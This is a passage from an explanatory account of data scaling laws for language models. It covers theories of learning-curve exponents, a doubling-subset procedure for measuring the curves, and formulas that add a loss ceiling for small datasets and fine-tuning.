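Hutter and Dębowski both attribute slow learning to rare items. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested this idea on an artificial language with a grammar. Each text starts from one hidden symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two others, further rules replace each of those, and so on down to the visible tokens. The researchers could make some rules common and others rare, with frequencies that follow a power law with the same a as in Hutter's formula.

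They found that the effect of the rules' frequencies depended on the task. When a network had to name the hidden symbol at the top, its error eventually fell with Hutter's exponent, a/(1 + a), after a long initial phase that grew longer as the grammar became more complex. When the network had to predict the last token from the others, as text models do, the frequencies changed the curve's floor and finer details but not its overall slope.

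The slope came from the levels of the grammar. In one experiment, the language had 32 symbols at each level and eight rules for each symbol. In theory, each further level takes 8² = 64 times as much data to learn, because it has to be inferred from weaker statistical links between tokens. Learning a level divides the excess loss by 32/8 = 4. Since 64^(1/3) = 4, the exponent is 1/3. The learning curves of four-layer transformers agreed with this slope whether all the rules were equally common or a single rule was used every time.

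This is evidence that word frequency alone doesn't explain the power law for text models, though it comes from a language much simpler than English. Every sentence in that language has the same tree structure, and every rule applies regardless of context.

### How usable context grows with data

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and Wyart, with two researchers at Stanford, applied the same idea to real text. They argue that more data lowers the loss mainly by letting a model use words further back, and that two measurements on the text are enough to calculate the exponent. One of these measurements is called β in their paper. In the rest of this account of their theory, **β describes how quickly correlations fade with distance, not the slope of the learning curve.**

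The theory starts with the correlation between tokens n places apart. For every pair of tokens, one can compare how often they occur n places apart with how often they would do so by chance. The differences form a large table, and the strength of its strongest pattern (its largest singular value) measures how much one token reveals about another at that distance. It fades as a power of the distance:

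correlation strength ∝ n^(−β)

A model has only a sample from which to learn these correlations. With D tokens, the frequencies in the table have random errors of about D^(−1/2), the same square root as in the coin-flip example. The correlation at distance n stands out only if it is larger than this noise, so n^(−β) must exceed a constant times D^(−1/2). Rearranging gives the amount of text needed before tokens n places back become useful:

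D_n ∝ n^(2β)

Equivalently, the usable context n* grows with the amount of text as

n*(D) ∝ D^(1/(2β))

Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. If H_n is the unpredictability that remains when the previous n tokens are known, and H_∞ is its limit for unlimited context, the theory assumes that

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

Substituting the usable context for n gives the learning curve:

L(D) − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

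For TinyStories, the collection of simple stories, the researchers measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Doubling the usable context therefore takes about 3.4 (2^1.76) times as much text and lowers the excess loss by about 20%. This gives the learning curve an exponent of 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185.

The theory's assumption about H_n is another form of Hilberg's hypothesis. If the same decay continued over the whole corpus, Dębowski's limit on the exponent would be γ. The theory predicts a smaller exponent, γ/(2β), where 2β is about 1.8 for both collections the team studied. According to the theory, models learn more slowly than the limit allows because they must first pick out faint correlations from noise.

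The calculation leaves out the error that remains when a model has enough data to detect that a nearby token matters but still uses it badly. The theory assumes that this error shrinks faster than the usable context grows. If it shrank more slowly, it would set the slope of the learning curve. The team expects the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that count word sequences. The team tested it on a transformer trained on TinyStories, using contexts of up to 12 tokens, and found that the error did shrink faster than the overall curve.

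If the assumption holds for a broad class of deep networks, those networks should all have the same exponent on the same text, though some may have lower losses than others. That would explain why Hestness and colleagues found that better models lowered the curve without making it steeper.

### Predictions and trained models

To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on samples of TinyStories and of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most of the models had about 98 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes for each dataset size, and checked whether larger models did better. They then took the lowest loss for each dataset size among models with different maximum context lengths.

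| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all fitted datasets (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

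The agreement is good, especially since the researchers adjusted no parameters to fit the learning curves. But on TinyStories the measured exponent decreases as larger datasets are added to the fit, and with all 12 sizes its interval barely touches the predicted interval. The researchers expect some flattening once the usable context approaches the longest context the model can read. A loss floor would also flatten the curves, because the team fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss, while the theory describes only the loss above the floor.

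The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths n should coincide if one divides the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplies the loss by n^γ. They largely did on both collections. The exception was a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. Using β = 0.65 in the formula would give a data exponent of 0.25, yet the model's learning curve was compatible with 0.185. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy.

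The two inputs also vary in quality. There are too many possible contexts to measure H_n by counting, so the team estimated γ from the losses of models trained on the largest samples. The prediction therefore needs at least one well-trained model as well as the text. Different kinds of model gave similar values of γ, which suggests γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the central estimate of γ uses only three context lengths. The correlations in WikiText also change slope at a distance of about 32 tokens, and the team used only the part before the change.

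The largest samples in these experiments made only a few tens of tokens of context usable. The researchers say their tests therefore reach the scale of a few sentences. They leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

### A data threshold for each context length

If this theory is right, each context length n has its own threshold, D_n, the amount of text a model needs before it can use a token n places back. The power law therefore has no single starting point. On TinyStories the thresholds grow as n^1.76, so using a token 10 places back takes about 58 times as much text as using the previous token. At 30 places it takes about 400 times as much, and at 100 places about 3,300 times.

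Researchers usually report the loss averaged over all positions in the context, some with only one or two tokens before them and others with hundreds. As the dataset grows, it passes a series of thresholds, each of which lets the model use slightly more context. Because the thresholds are close together, the average loss falls smoothly. Each doubling of the TinyStories dataset extends the usable context by about 48%, so the gain from one doubling looks much like the gain from the next.

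A dataset can therefore be large enough for one part of the task and too small for another. It might contain plenty of evidence about which word follows "of" but almost none about how the start of a paragraph affects its end. The total curve can be in the power-law region while the model still cannot use most of the longer contexts. The theory requires that some contexts remain to be learned, because learning to use them keeps the loss falling at the same rate.

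It also implies that a model's context length can end the power-law region before the loss reaches the floor of the language. A model that reads at most 64 tokens at a time cannot benefit from correlations at a distance of 100, so its curve should flatten once the usable context approaches 64. Anyone using a short-context model could mistake this flattening for the floor of the language.

The theory does not predict how many tokens it takes to reach the power-law region. The relation D_n ∝ n^(2β) gives the ratios between thresholds but leaves out a constant, which depends on the corpus and vocabulary size. Finding where the power law starts therefore requires training models, although measurements of β and γ can predict its slope.

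### Power laws from data that have none

All of these accounts attribute the power law to the structure of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues challenged them by removing that structure. They generated a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, then produced sequences by stepping repeatedly from one point to a random neighbour, with each point serving as a token. The sequences did not follow Zipf's law, because no point was much more common than the others, and the correlations between steps faded exponentially rather than slowly. Longer context could not help predict the next step either, because that step depends only on the current point.

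Two-layer transformers trained on these sequences still followed power laws, with a floor and an average data exponent of 0.75. The exponent was 0.68 for a smaller network of 1,000 points. It was 1.36 for a network of 50,000 points and 2 million links, but the fit was much poorer.

To check that these were power laws, Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted each curve with an exponential, a + b·e^(−cD). They report that the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case they studied. But their averages for single experiments range from about 6 times smaller for a four-layer transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu to about 390 times smaller for sequences built from pairs of English tokens.

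However, fitting the data better than an exponential is only weak evidence for a power law. An exponential has a single characteristic scale, beyond which the excess loss quickly disappears, so almost any curve that keeps falling slowly over a wide range will fit better. The learning curve for Hutter's finite word list is a sum of exponentials that looks like a power law over a moderate range, and ruling out a single exponential does not rule out such a sum.

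The experiments still refute the claim that a power-law learning curve needs power-law data. They are weaker evidence against the explanations of why text has such a small exponent. Learning a table of next steps by counting would give an exponent of 1, and the exponents for the random networks ranged from 0.68 to 1.36. In the same study, small transformers trained on FineWeb-Edu had average exponents between 0.36 and 0.55. Both sets of fits included a floor, and each model saw its data once. Something in text makes learning slower than on the random networks, and the best candidates are still rare items and weak long-range correlations.

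The theory of growing context is also consistent with the results on random networks. In its general form, the model both extends its usable context and learns to use the context it already has, and the slower process sets the slope. On a random network, only the immediately preceding token matters, so the whole curve comes from learning to use that token well. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might instead develop inside the model during training, even when the data have none, but they did not test this.

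Their random-network curves depended on a careful search of training settings, and in nearly all their experiments, including those on language, the fitted values changed with the range of sizes used in the fit.

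## How to trace the curve with subsets that double in size

Fitted exponents depend on the range of dataset sizes and on the training settings, so measuring a learning curve requires many evenly spread sizes and a fair search for good settings at each one. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues described a way to do this with a series of subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. Kim and colleagues used a shorter series of the same kind, with four dataset sizes.

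### The procedure

Hestness and colleagues began with a model design that already did well on a large corpus, and reproduced its published results. They chose corpora so large that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the text would still be useful. From there, the procedure has six steps:

1. Shuffle the corpus.
2. Cut subsets from it that cover two to three orders of magnitude in steps of about two, such as 0.1% of the corpus, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on.
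3. Set aside one validation set, which is text for measuring the loss, and make sure it overlaps none of the subsets. Score every model on it.
4. Train a grid of models on the smallest subset, varying the number of layers and their width, and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Find the best model for the largest subset too.
5. Move up one subset at a time. Use the best model size for the current subset to predict a range of sizes for the next, and train models across that range. In most cases, also try several learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments).
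6. Plot the lowest validation loss for each subset against the subset's size, on log-log axes.

Step 5 saves a lot of work because the best model size grows predictably. Once the trend is clear from the first few subsets, the experimenter can search a narrow range of sizes. For two-layer LSTMs, the best size grew as the 0.69 power of the dataset size, so the model needed about 1.6 times as many parameters for each doubling of the text, or about 120 times as many over ten doublings. The character models trained with Adam needed about 1.9 times as many parameters per doubling.

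Other settings also need adjusting. Viering and Loog warn that tuning once and keeping the settings fixed gives a worse curve than tuning at each size, because the best values can depend strongly on the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues found, for example, that smaller training sets often need smaller batches. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020), Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues reduced the computation spent on tuning image classifiers by choosing the initial learning rate on one subset and reusing it for the others, but they worked out a new schedule for lowering it at each size.

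The 2017 procedure's treatment of weight decay is out of date. Hestness and colleagues removed weight decay and similar methods to see how large a model had to be to overfit each subset. Kim and colleagues later found that strong weight decay lowers the loss on limited text, so it now belongs among the settings to tune.

### Choosing the text for each subset

Shuffling gives each subset roughly the same mix of texts as the whole corpus. If Banko and Brill had stored their news, literature and other texts one after another and cut their samples from the beginning, the small samples might have held only news. The error could then have dropped suddenly at the size where the first novels appeared, and the curve would have reflected changes in the kind of text as well as the amount.

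For models that use long contexts, it is best to shuffle whole documents, because shuffling sentences would destroy the links between them. But a million words may then come from only a thousand or so documents, and a few odd ones can skew the sample. Keeping each source's share of the text the same in every subset reduces this risk. Viering and Loog note that researchers who draw learning curves for classifiers often similarly keep the class proportions fixed.

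The subsets can be nested, so that each contains the one before, or independent, with no text in common. Nested subsets need about half as much text in total, because the largest contains all the others. They also make neighbouring points easier to compare, since half of each subset is the previous one. However, if the smallest subset is unusual, it also affects the next few sizes, with its share of the text halving each time. This can look like a real bend in the curve, a problem that independent subsets avoid.

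Hoiem and colleagues combined the two approaches by dividing the same training set in several ways. They trained one model on all 400 images per class, two on separate halves, four on quarters, eight on eighths and 16 on sixteenths. Models trained on subsets of the same size shared no images, so the differences between them showed how much the result depended on the sample.

Repeats matter most for the small subsets. Hoiem and colleagues modelled the variance between runs on n training examples as

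σ²(n) = σ₀² + s²/n

where σ₀² comes from random starting values and the randomness of training, and s²/n comes from the choice of examples. The second part shrinks as the subset grows, while the first stays the same. Small subsets therefore vary more, but they are also the cheapest to repeat. Averaging four runs with different samples and seeds halves the random error.

The average or median of the repeats is the right figure to plot, because the lowest loss among many repeats partly reflects luck. Choosing the lowest loss does make sense when comparing different settings. For their fixed-size translation models, Hestness and colleagues recorded the lowest validation error in each run and took the median over several seeds.

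### Counting the text and measuring the loss

The horizontal axis should count only the text the model trains on. Hestness and colleagues trained their character models on at most 150 characters of each sequence and left the discarded text out of the dataset size. If truncation removes 20% of every subset, counting the removed text leaves the slope unchanged but shifts the whole curve to the right, so a power law that begins at 8 million words would seem to begin at 10 million.

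Training on the same text more than once does not increase the size of a subset. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) uses D for the number of distinct training examples and T for the total number the model processes, including repeats. A learning curve plots loss against D, so ten passes over a million words are plotted at D = 1 million, although T = 10 million. The vocabulary should also stay the same for every subset, because changing the tokens changes the unit of the loss.

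The validation set has to be large enough to measure small differences. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats. If the tokens were independent, the average loss over 10,000 tokens would have a standard error of 0.03 nats. That is a sixth of the gain when a doubling lowers the loss from 4.00 to 3.82. With a million tokens, the standard error would be 0.003 nats. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real errors are larger. Using the same validation set for every model helps, because difficult text then raises all the losses together.

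Using the same validation set to choose settings and to report the loss makes the reported losses slightly too low, because the chosen settings did well on that set partly by luck. Hoiem and colleagues avoided this by holding out 20% of their images for measuring the curve and choosing settings with the other 80%.

Each point on the curve is the lowest validation loss that a run reaches. If the run stops long before its planned end, the learning rate is still high and that loss is higher than necessary. The number of passes over the subset therefore needs tuning so that the learning rate finishes falling at about the point where the loss is lowest. At 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues found that 16 passes were best for their two smaller models and eight for their two larger ones.

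To decide when to stop training, Hoiem and colleagues first trained a model on two-thirds of each subset and checked when its error on the remaining third stopped improving. They then trained a new model on the whole subset with the same schedule and number of passes.

### A schedule from 1 million to 1,024 million words

Suppose a team has a little over a billion words and wants a learning curve that starts at 1 million. Ten doublings give 11 subsets, of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 million words. A translation experiment described later covers the same range of fractions, from 1/1,024 of a corpus to the whole. At 1.4 tokens per word, the subsets run from 1.4 million to about 1.4 billion tokens.

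With one pass over each subset, the 11 runs process

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 million words

In any doubling series, the total number of words is twice the size of the largest subset, minus the size of the smallest. So if all the models are the same size, the ten smaller runs together take about as much compute as the largest one. The seven smallest runs, up to 64 million words, account for 6% of the total.

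If the model grows with the data, the smaller runs take even less computing relative to the largest. The computing for one pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of words. The best model size grows as D^0.69, so each doubling of the data multiplies the computing by 2^1.69, or about 3.2. All ten smaller runs together then need only about 45% as much computing as the largest.

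Repeated passes and tuning take far more computation than the extra subsets. The next table assumes ten passes per run, which is within the range that Kim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found best for limited text. It counts words processed, including repeats, and treats all models as the same size.

| Work | Words processed |
|---|---|
| One run per subset, one pass each | 2 billion |
| One run per subset, ten passes each | 20 billion |
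| Ten passes each, with 32 settings tried on the smallest subset and 8 on every other | 164 billion |
| The same, plus two repeats of the best run on each subset up to 128 million words | 169 billion |

The full programme processes about 80 times as many words as the single passes. Trying eight settings on the largest subset accounts for nearly half of this total, and the 32 trials on the smallest account for only 0.2%. A thorough search on the small subsets therefore adds little to the total, and most of the savings come from carrying settings forward so that the largest subsets need few trials. Reducing the trials on the largest subset from eight to three would cut the total by 30%. But if the settings carried forward are poor, the losses on the largest subsets will be too high and the curve will look flatter than it should.

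Tracing learning curves can take a lot of computing time. Hestness and colleagues estimated that their 2017 results, which also covered translation, images and speech, took the equivalent of about 50 years on one graphics processor. Single runs lasted up to six weeks.

### Doubling or tenfold steps

Doubling spaces the points equally on a logarithmic axis, because ln(2D) − ln D is always ln 2. Steps of a fixed number of words would crowd the points together at the right. Going from 1 million to 1,024 million words in steps of 1 million would take 1,024 runs, half of them within the last doubling. A single pass for each run would total 525 billion words. Viering and Loog recommend saving computation by using a geometric series, in which each size is a fixed multiple of the one before, but the multiple still has to be chosen.

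Tenfold steps cover the same range with fewer runs. The table compares the two schedules, with each run making one pass over its subset. The last two rows use a hypothetical onset size of 30 million words and a random error of 0.5% in each loss.

| | Doubling | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subset sizes (million words) | 1, 2, 4, … 1,024 | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 |
| Runs | 11 | 4 |
| Words processed | 2,047 million | 1,111 million |
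| Slopes between neighbouring sizes | 10 | 3 |
| Slopes entirely above the onset | 5 | 1 |
| Typical error in each slope | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Doubling takes less than twice as much text as tenfold steps and gives more than three times as many slopes. The extra slopes matter most when the onset size is unknown. With tenfold steps, only the subsets of 100 million and 1,000 million words lie above the imagined onset, and a straight line always fits two points, so the experimenter could not tell whether the slope had settled. Doubling leaves six points above the onset and can locate the onset to within a factor of about two if the noise is low enough.

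Doubling puts neighbouring losses close together, so random errors have a larger effect on each slope. A slope error of 0.010 is about 15% of an exponent of 0.066. But the experimenter can reduce the error to about 0.003 by calculating the slope across three doublings, from D to 8D. With a tenfold series, the experimenter would have to train more models to fill in the missing sizes.

Predicting which model will do best on a full dataset takes fewer sizes than tracing the curve. Didyk, Yarish and colleagues (2023) tried to do this for many image classifiers in *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification*. Results at a single small size were a poor guide. The best classifier on 1,800 plant images came fifth on 90,000, and the best on 90,000 had been third on 1,800. Two sizes generally gave better predictions than one, especially when they were far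 apart, but using more than two helped negligibly.

That result does not support using two sizes to find a power-law region. Didyk and colleagues assumed a power law and needed only two points to calculate its two constants. Testing whether the power law holds takes more points, because a power law can be fitted through any two. Hoiem and colleagues suggest that four models, trained on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, may be enough for a routine comparison of classifiers. When they repeatedly fitted curves to four simulated measurements, the estimates of error and slope near the largest size were stable, but the estimated error floor varied widely.

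### Why checkpoints cannot replace separate runs

Checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) taken from the longest run at 1 million words, 2 million, 4 million and so on are a poor substitute for the other ten runs. One reason, described earlier, is that the learning rate is still too high in the middle of a run. When Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at each level of computing in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, all the points they selected came from the last 15% of a run.

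Trainers can now avoid that obstacle with little extra compute by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run. To get a finished model at a given point, the trainer copies the current state and lowers the learning rate to zero on the copy, while the main run continues. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for a family of large language models and notes that it makes checkpoints at different token counts comparable. In experiments with models of 33 million to 360 million parameters, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that such branches were about as reliable as runs trained from scratch for each length. Branching could cut the number of full training runs in scaling experiments by a factor of about ten.

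Even ordinary checkpoints can help predict how a long run on plentiful text will turn out. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), formulas fitted to losses from throughout training gave much better predictions than formulas fitted only to final losses.

None of these methods gives the lowest loss that a limited dataset can yield. A branch taken at 100 million tokens has seen each token once, whereas Yang and colleagues' models needed many passes to reach their lowest loss on subsets of that size or smaller. In Bryant and Liu's notation, T equals D throughout a single-pass run, so we can't use the curve to separate the effect of more text from that of more training. A branch could go back over its own text ten times, but it would share only the first pass with the main run, and every later pass would have to be trained separately.

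The checkpoints also come from a model of one size, so they cannot form a composite learning curve. If the best size grows 120-fold over ten doublings, a single model cannot suit both ends of the range. Because all the checkpoints share the same starting weights and order of text, a chance effect early in the run can carry over into later points.

Separate runs also take less compute than their number suggests. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), training a separate model for each compute budget took roughly twice as much compute as training one long run for each model size. The doubling schedule has about the same ratio, since all 11 runs together use 2,047 million words and the largest alone uses 1,024 million.

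## Why the curve has a different shape for very small datasets

In the power-law formulas, loss grows without limit as the dataset shrinks, but a real model can always do at least as well as guessing. The measured curve must therefore diverge from the fitted one before the predicted loss exceeds the loss from guessing.

### The ceiling on the loss

A text model normally starts training with small random parameters, so its first predictions are close to uniform and its loss is close to ln V. Training on a tiny dataset can then push the loss on unseen text far above ln V, because a model that has memorised a few hundred words makes confident predictions that are mostly wrong for new text. But each point on a learning curve is the lowest loss on unseen text at any time in a run, including the start, so it is about ln V at worst, even with a training set of one sentence.

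This gives a quick check on published laws. The table shows the dataset size at which three laws from earlier sections reach the uniform baseline.

| Fitted law | Exponent | Uniform baseline (nats) | Size at which the law reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | 0.066, no floor | 9.21 | about 170 words |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095, no floor | 10.82 | about 700 tokens |
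| Hoffmann and colleagues' data, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.367, with floor | 10.37 | about 3.4 million tokens |

The law cannot hold below the size in the last column, so the onset size cannot be smaller than that. The first two limits are too low to be useful, since nobody trains a text model on 700 tokens. The third is much higher because its exponent is much larger and because it comes from models trained on each token only once.

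### Word frequencies as a better guess

Uniform guessing predicts text poorly because a few words are very common and most are rare. A model that ignores context and assigns each word a probability equal to its overall frequency does much better. Its loss is called the unigram loss (a unigram is a single token). *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) estimates the frequencies by counting each token in the Pile, a large public text collection, and dividing by the total number of tokens.

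Zipf's law gives an estimate of the gain. If r is a word's rank by frequency, the unigram loss for a vocabulary of V words is

L_unigram = ln S + (1/S) Σ (ln r)/r, where S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V

If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, a model that predicts from those frequencies alone has a loss of about 6.6 nats per word for a 10,000-word vocabulary, compared with 9.2 for uniform guessing. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the loss is about 7.6 nats per token, compared with 10.8. Real frequencies do not follow Zipf's law exactly, especially when the tokens are pieces of words, but a reduction of two or three nats is the right order of magnitude.

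Little text is needed to get most of this saving. By the counting formula given earlier, (V − 1)/(2D), estimating 10,000 frequencies from 100,000 words costs only about 0.05 nats. The lower baseline also tightens the limit on the onset size. The word-model law of Hestness and colleagues reaches 6.6 nats at about 27,000 words, whereas it does not reach the uniform baseline until 170. (The frequencies have to be learned too, so the true crossing is at a somewhat smaller size.)

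Neural networks learn word frequencies early. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) followed four models through training and found that their predictions first moved towards the unigram frequencies, then away from them as the models learned to use context. The effect was strongest in the models based on LSTMs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that the predictions of five copies of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model, trained from different random seeds, first tracked the frequencies of single tokens, then those of longer and longer sequences. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) supports the same order with a different test, which measured how well training checkpoints of the Pythia models predicted artificial text that matched real text only in either its token frequencies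 or its frequencies of short sequences.

These results describe training curves, so they show what a network learns first when it has plenty of text rather than what it can learn from a small amount. The two are probably related, though, because the statistics a network learns first are also those that need the fewest examples to estimate.

An experimenter can supply the token frequencies before training starts. A text model's last step adds a number called a bias to each token's score. If each bias is the logarithm of the token's frequency and the rest of each score is near zero, the model's first predictions are the unigram frequencies. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) tried this on translation models, which reached better translation scores earlier in training and finished with comparable or better results. A learning curve for such models would start near the unigram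 loss instead of ln V, so the height of the ceiling depends partly on how the experimenter initialises the model.

Hestness and colleagues wrote that models in the small-data region do only as well as "best" or "random" guessing, which covers both guessing from frequencies and guessing uniformly. Their clearest evidence came from classifying photographs into 1,000 about equally common classes, where the two kinds of guessing do equally well. In text, guessing from frequencies does much better. For example, a loss of 8 nats with GPT-2's vocabulary is well below the uniform-guessing loss of ln V ≈ 10.8 nats, where V is the vocabulary size, but a table of token frequencies would probably achieve a lower loss still.

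### Formulas that level off on the left

The first formula to join a ceiling to a power law for neural networks came from Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They took an ordinary power law with a floor, P, and limited it as follows:

L = L0 × P/√(P² + η²)

Here L0 is the loss from guessing, and η sets where the transition happens. When P is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss stays at L0. When P is much smaller, the loss is proportional to P and follows the power law.

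Rosenfeld and colleagues used three text collections of 0.9 million, 2 million and 100 million words, each halved up to five times, so the smallest sample had about 28,000 words. They noted that a model with no data and a model with no capacity may have different guessing levels, since a model too small to use context could still learn word frequencies. For text they therefore estimated L0 from the data instead of setting it to ln V. After fitting their curve to results from the smaller models and datasets of the largest collection, they predicted the losses of the larger ones with an average error of 0.5%. But they described the shape they chose for the transition as "solely a convenience" and left its true shape to later work. They also warned that predictions can fail when the fitted points lie near the guessing level, where there is little signal.

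Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, showed what goes wrong without a ceiling. They generated random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, divided them into two classes with a plane, and flipped 20% of the labels. No classifier can get below a 20% error rate on such data, so the floor was known exactly. The learning curve of a simple classifier had three stages: a flat start near guessing, a stage of rapid improvement that was not yet a power law, and finally the power law. A power law with a floor gave accurate results only when the researchers discarded all the points from the first two stages. Their own formula worked with or without those points:

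(L − E)/(L0 − L)^α = kD^(−β)

With α = 0, this is the ordinary power law with a floor. With a positive α, the loss can approach L0 but never exceed it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) says that α controls how strongly the curve sticks to its starting level.

A more flexible option is the broken power law of Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which joins several power laws with smooth bends. With a flat start and one bend, it is

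L = E + (L0 − E) × (1 + (D/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

where d is the location of the bend, c is the exponent after it, and f sets how gradual it is. Caballero and colleagues compared this family with four older formulas, including the one by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, by fitting the early part of each curve and predicting the rest. Theirs was the most accurate on 75% of the language tasks, and the formula by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues was the most accurate on none. However, the broken power law has more constants to fit, and Caballero and colleagues found that a flat guessing region at the start is often absent from real measurements.

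These last two formulas share a special case. If α = 1 in one and f = 1/c in the other, both become

L = E + (L0 − E)/(1 + (D/D_mid)^β)

where D_mid is the dataset size at which the loss is halfway between ceiling and floor. On log-log axes, the slope of the excess loss is half its final value at D_mid. It reaches 90% of its final value when the dataset is 9^(1/β) times as large as D_mid. For β = 0.48 that is about 97 times, but for β = 0.24, close to the exponents Kim and colleagues measured, it is more than 9,000 times.

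These long transitions may come from the formula rather than from text. If the excess loss instead followed the square-root formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the slope would go from half its final value to 90% of it with only about 10 times as much data for β = 0.48 and about 97 times as much for β = 0.24. An onset size calculated from a fitted curve therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula, unless there are enough measurements in the transition to tell the formulas apart.

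### The flat part of the curve in fine-tuning

The best measurements of the transition in language models come from fine-tuning, in which a trained model is trained further on examples of a particular task. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into Chinese, summarising paragraphs, and following a mixture of instructions. For each task, they drew random subsets that doubled in size from 200 to 1,638,400 examples. They fine-tuned each model three times at each size, searched for good learning rates and batch sizes, and measured the loss on separate test examples.

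The curves began almost flat, grew steeper, and then became nearly straight on log-log axes. Lin and colleagues call the first part the "pre-power phase" and the straight part the "power phase". They proved that the usual formula cannot produce this shape. In its general form it is

L = (B/D^β + E)^α

and its slope on log-log axes is −αβ multiplied by the share of B/D^β in the bracket. That share only shrinks as D grows, so the curve can become flatter but never steeper.

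They changed the formula by adding one constant, D_l, and dropping α:

L = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

With no fine-tuning data, the new formula gives a loss of E + B/D_l instead of infinity. When D^β is much larger than D_l, the curve is an ordinary power law with a floor. The new formula's average error, measured on the logarithm of the loss, was 0.007 (about 0.7% of the loss), compared with 0.036 (about 3.6%) for the old one. Both formulas have four constants, so the better fit is not due to extra constants. The new formula is algebraically the same as the shared special case above, with D_mid = D_l^(1/β) and a ceiling of E + B/D_l.

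Lin and colleagues interpret D_l as the "pre-learned data size", meaning how much of the task the model already knew from its original training. Because D_l is added to D^β, it is equivalent to D_l^(1/β) examples. Suppose β is 0.5 and D_l is 100, so the model starts with knowledge worth 10,000 examples. Increasing the data from 200 to 400 examples lowers the excess loss by only about 5%, because the new examples add little to what the model already knows. Increasing it from 1.28 million to 2.56 million lowers the excess loss by about 28%, close to the 29% that a pure power law would give.

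This explains why the flat part is easy to see in fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch starts with no information about the language, so even a few thousand tokens improve its estimates of word frequencies, and its loss falls below the ceiling at dataset sizes that researchers rarely test. A fine-tuned model's loss starts far below ln V, and it may take thousands of task examples to outweigh the earlier training. A flat start in fine-tuning therefore means that the new data have not yet changed the model much, not that it is guessing. Lin and colleagues add that earlier studies of training from scratch and of transfer to computer code started at about 100,000 samples, when the models were already in the power phase.

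Some of Lin and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. Stronger models reached the power phase with fewer examples. If they differed only in having a larger D_l, the formula would put their transition later, so the other constants must differ too. Lin and colleagues also noticed that almost all the models had entered the power phase by the time their loss was below 2.2, and that harder tasks took more examples to get there. They could not explain the 2.2 figure, which is unlikely to be a universal threshold in nats per token because the 30 models did not all split text into the same tokens. They also did not establish whether the same phase appears outside standard fine-tuning.

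### A bounded law for data, model size and training length

Bryant and Liu built a formula with a ceiling for models trained from scratch:

L = E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

The quantity h measures how far the model is from ideal conditions. Its first term is large when the model has too few parameters (N), the second when training is too short (T, which counts all tokens processed, including repeats), and the third when there is too little distinct text (D) for a model of that size. If any term is very large, h/(1 + h) is close to 1 and the loss is close to L0. If h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, so the loss is approximately a floor plus a sum of power laws.

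Bryant and Liu set L0 to ln V for text instead of fitting it. This leaves one fewer constant to fit, but it ignores the lower baseline from word frequencies. Because the data term has a single exponent, the quick gain from learning word frequencies and the slow gain from learning to use context are modelled as one process.

They tested the formula on nine sets of results. They produced four themselves, on handwritten digits, photographs, a physics simulation and TinyStories, and took the other five from published studies of language models. For each set they hid either the runs that used the most computing or those with the most data, fitted the formula to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden losses. The formula had a lower typical error than five other formulas in 16 of the 18 tests, and in those tests the best competitor's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

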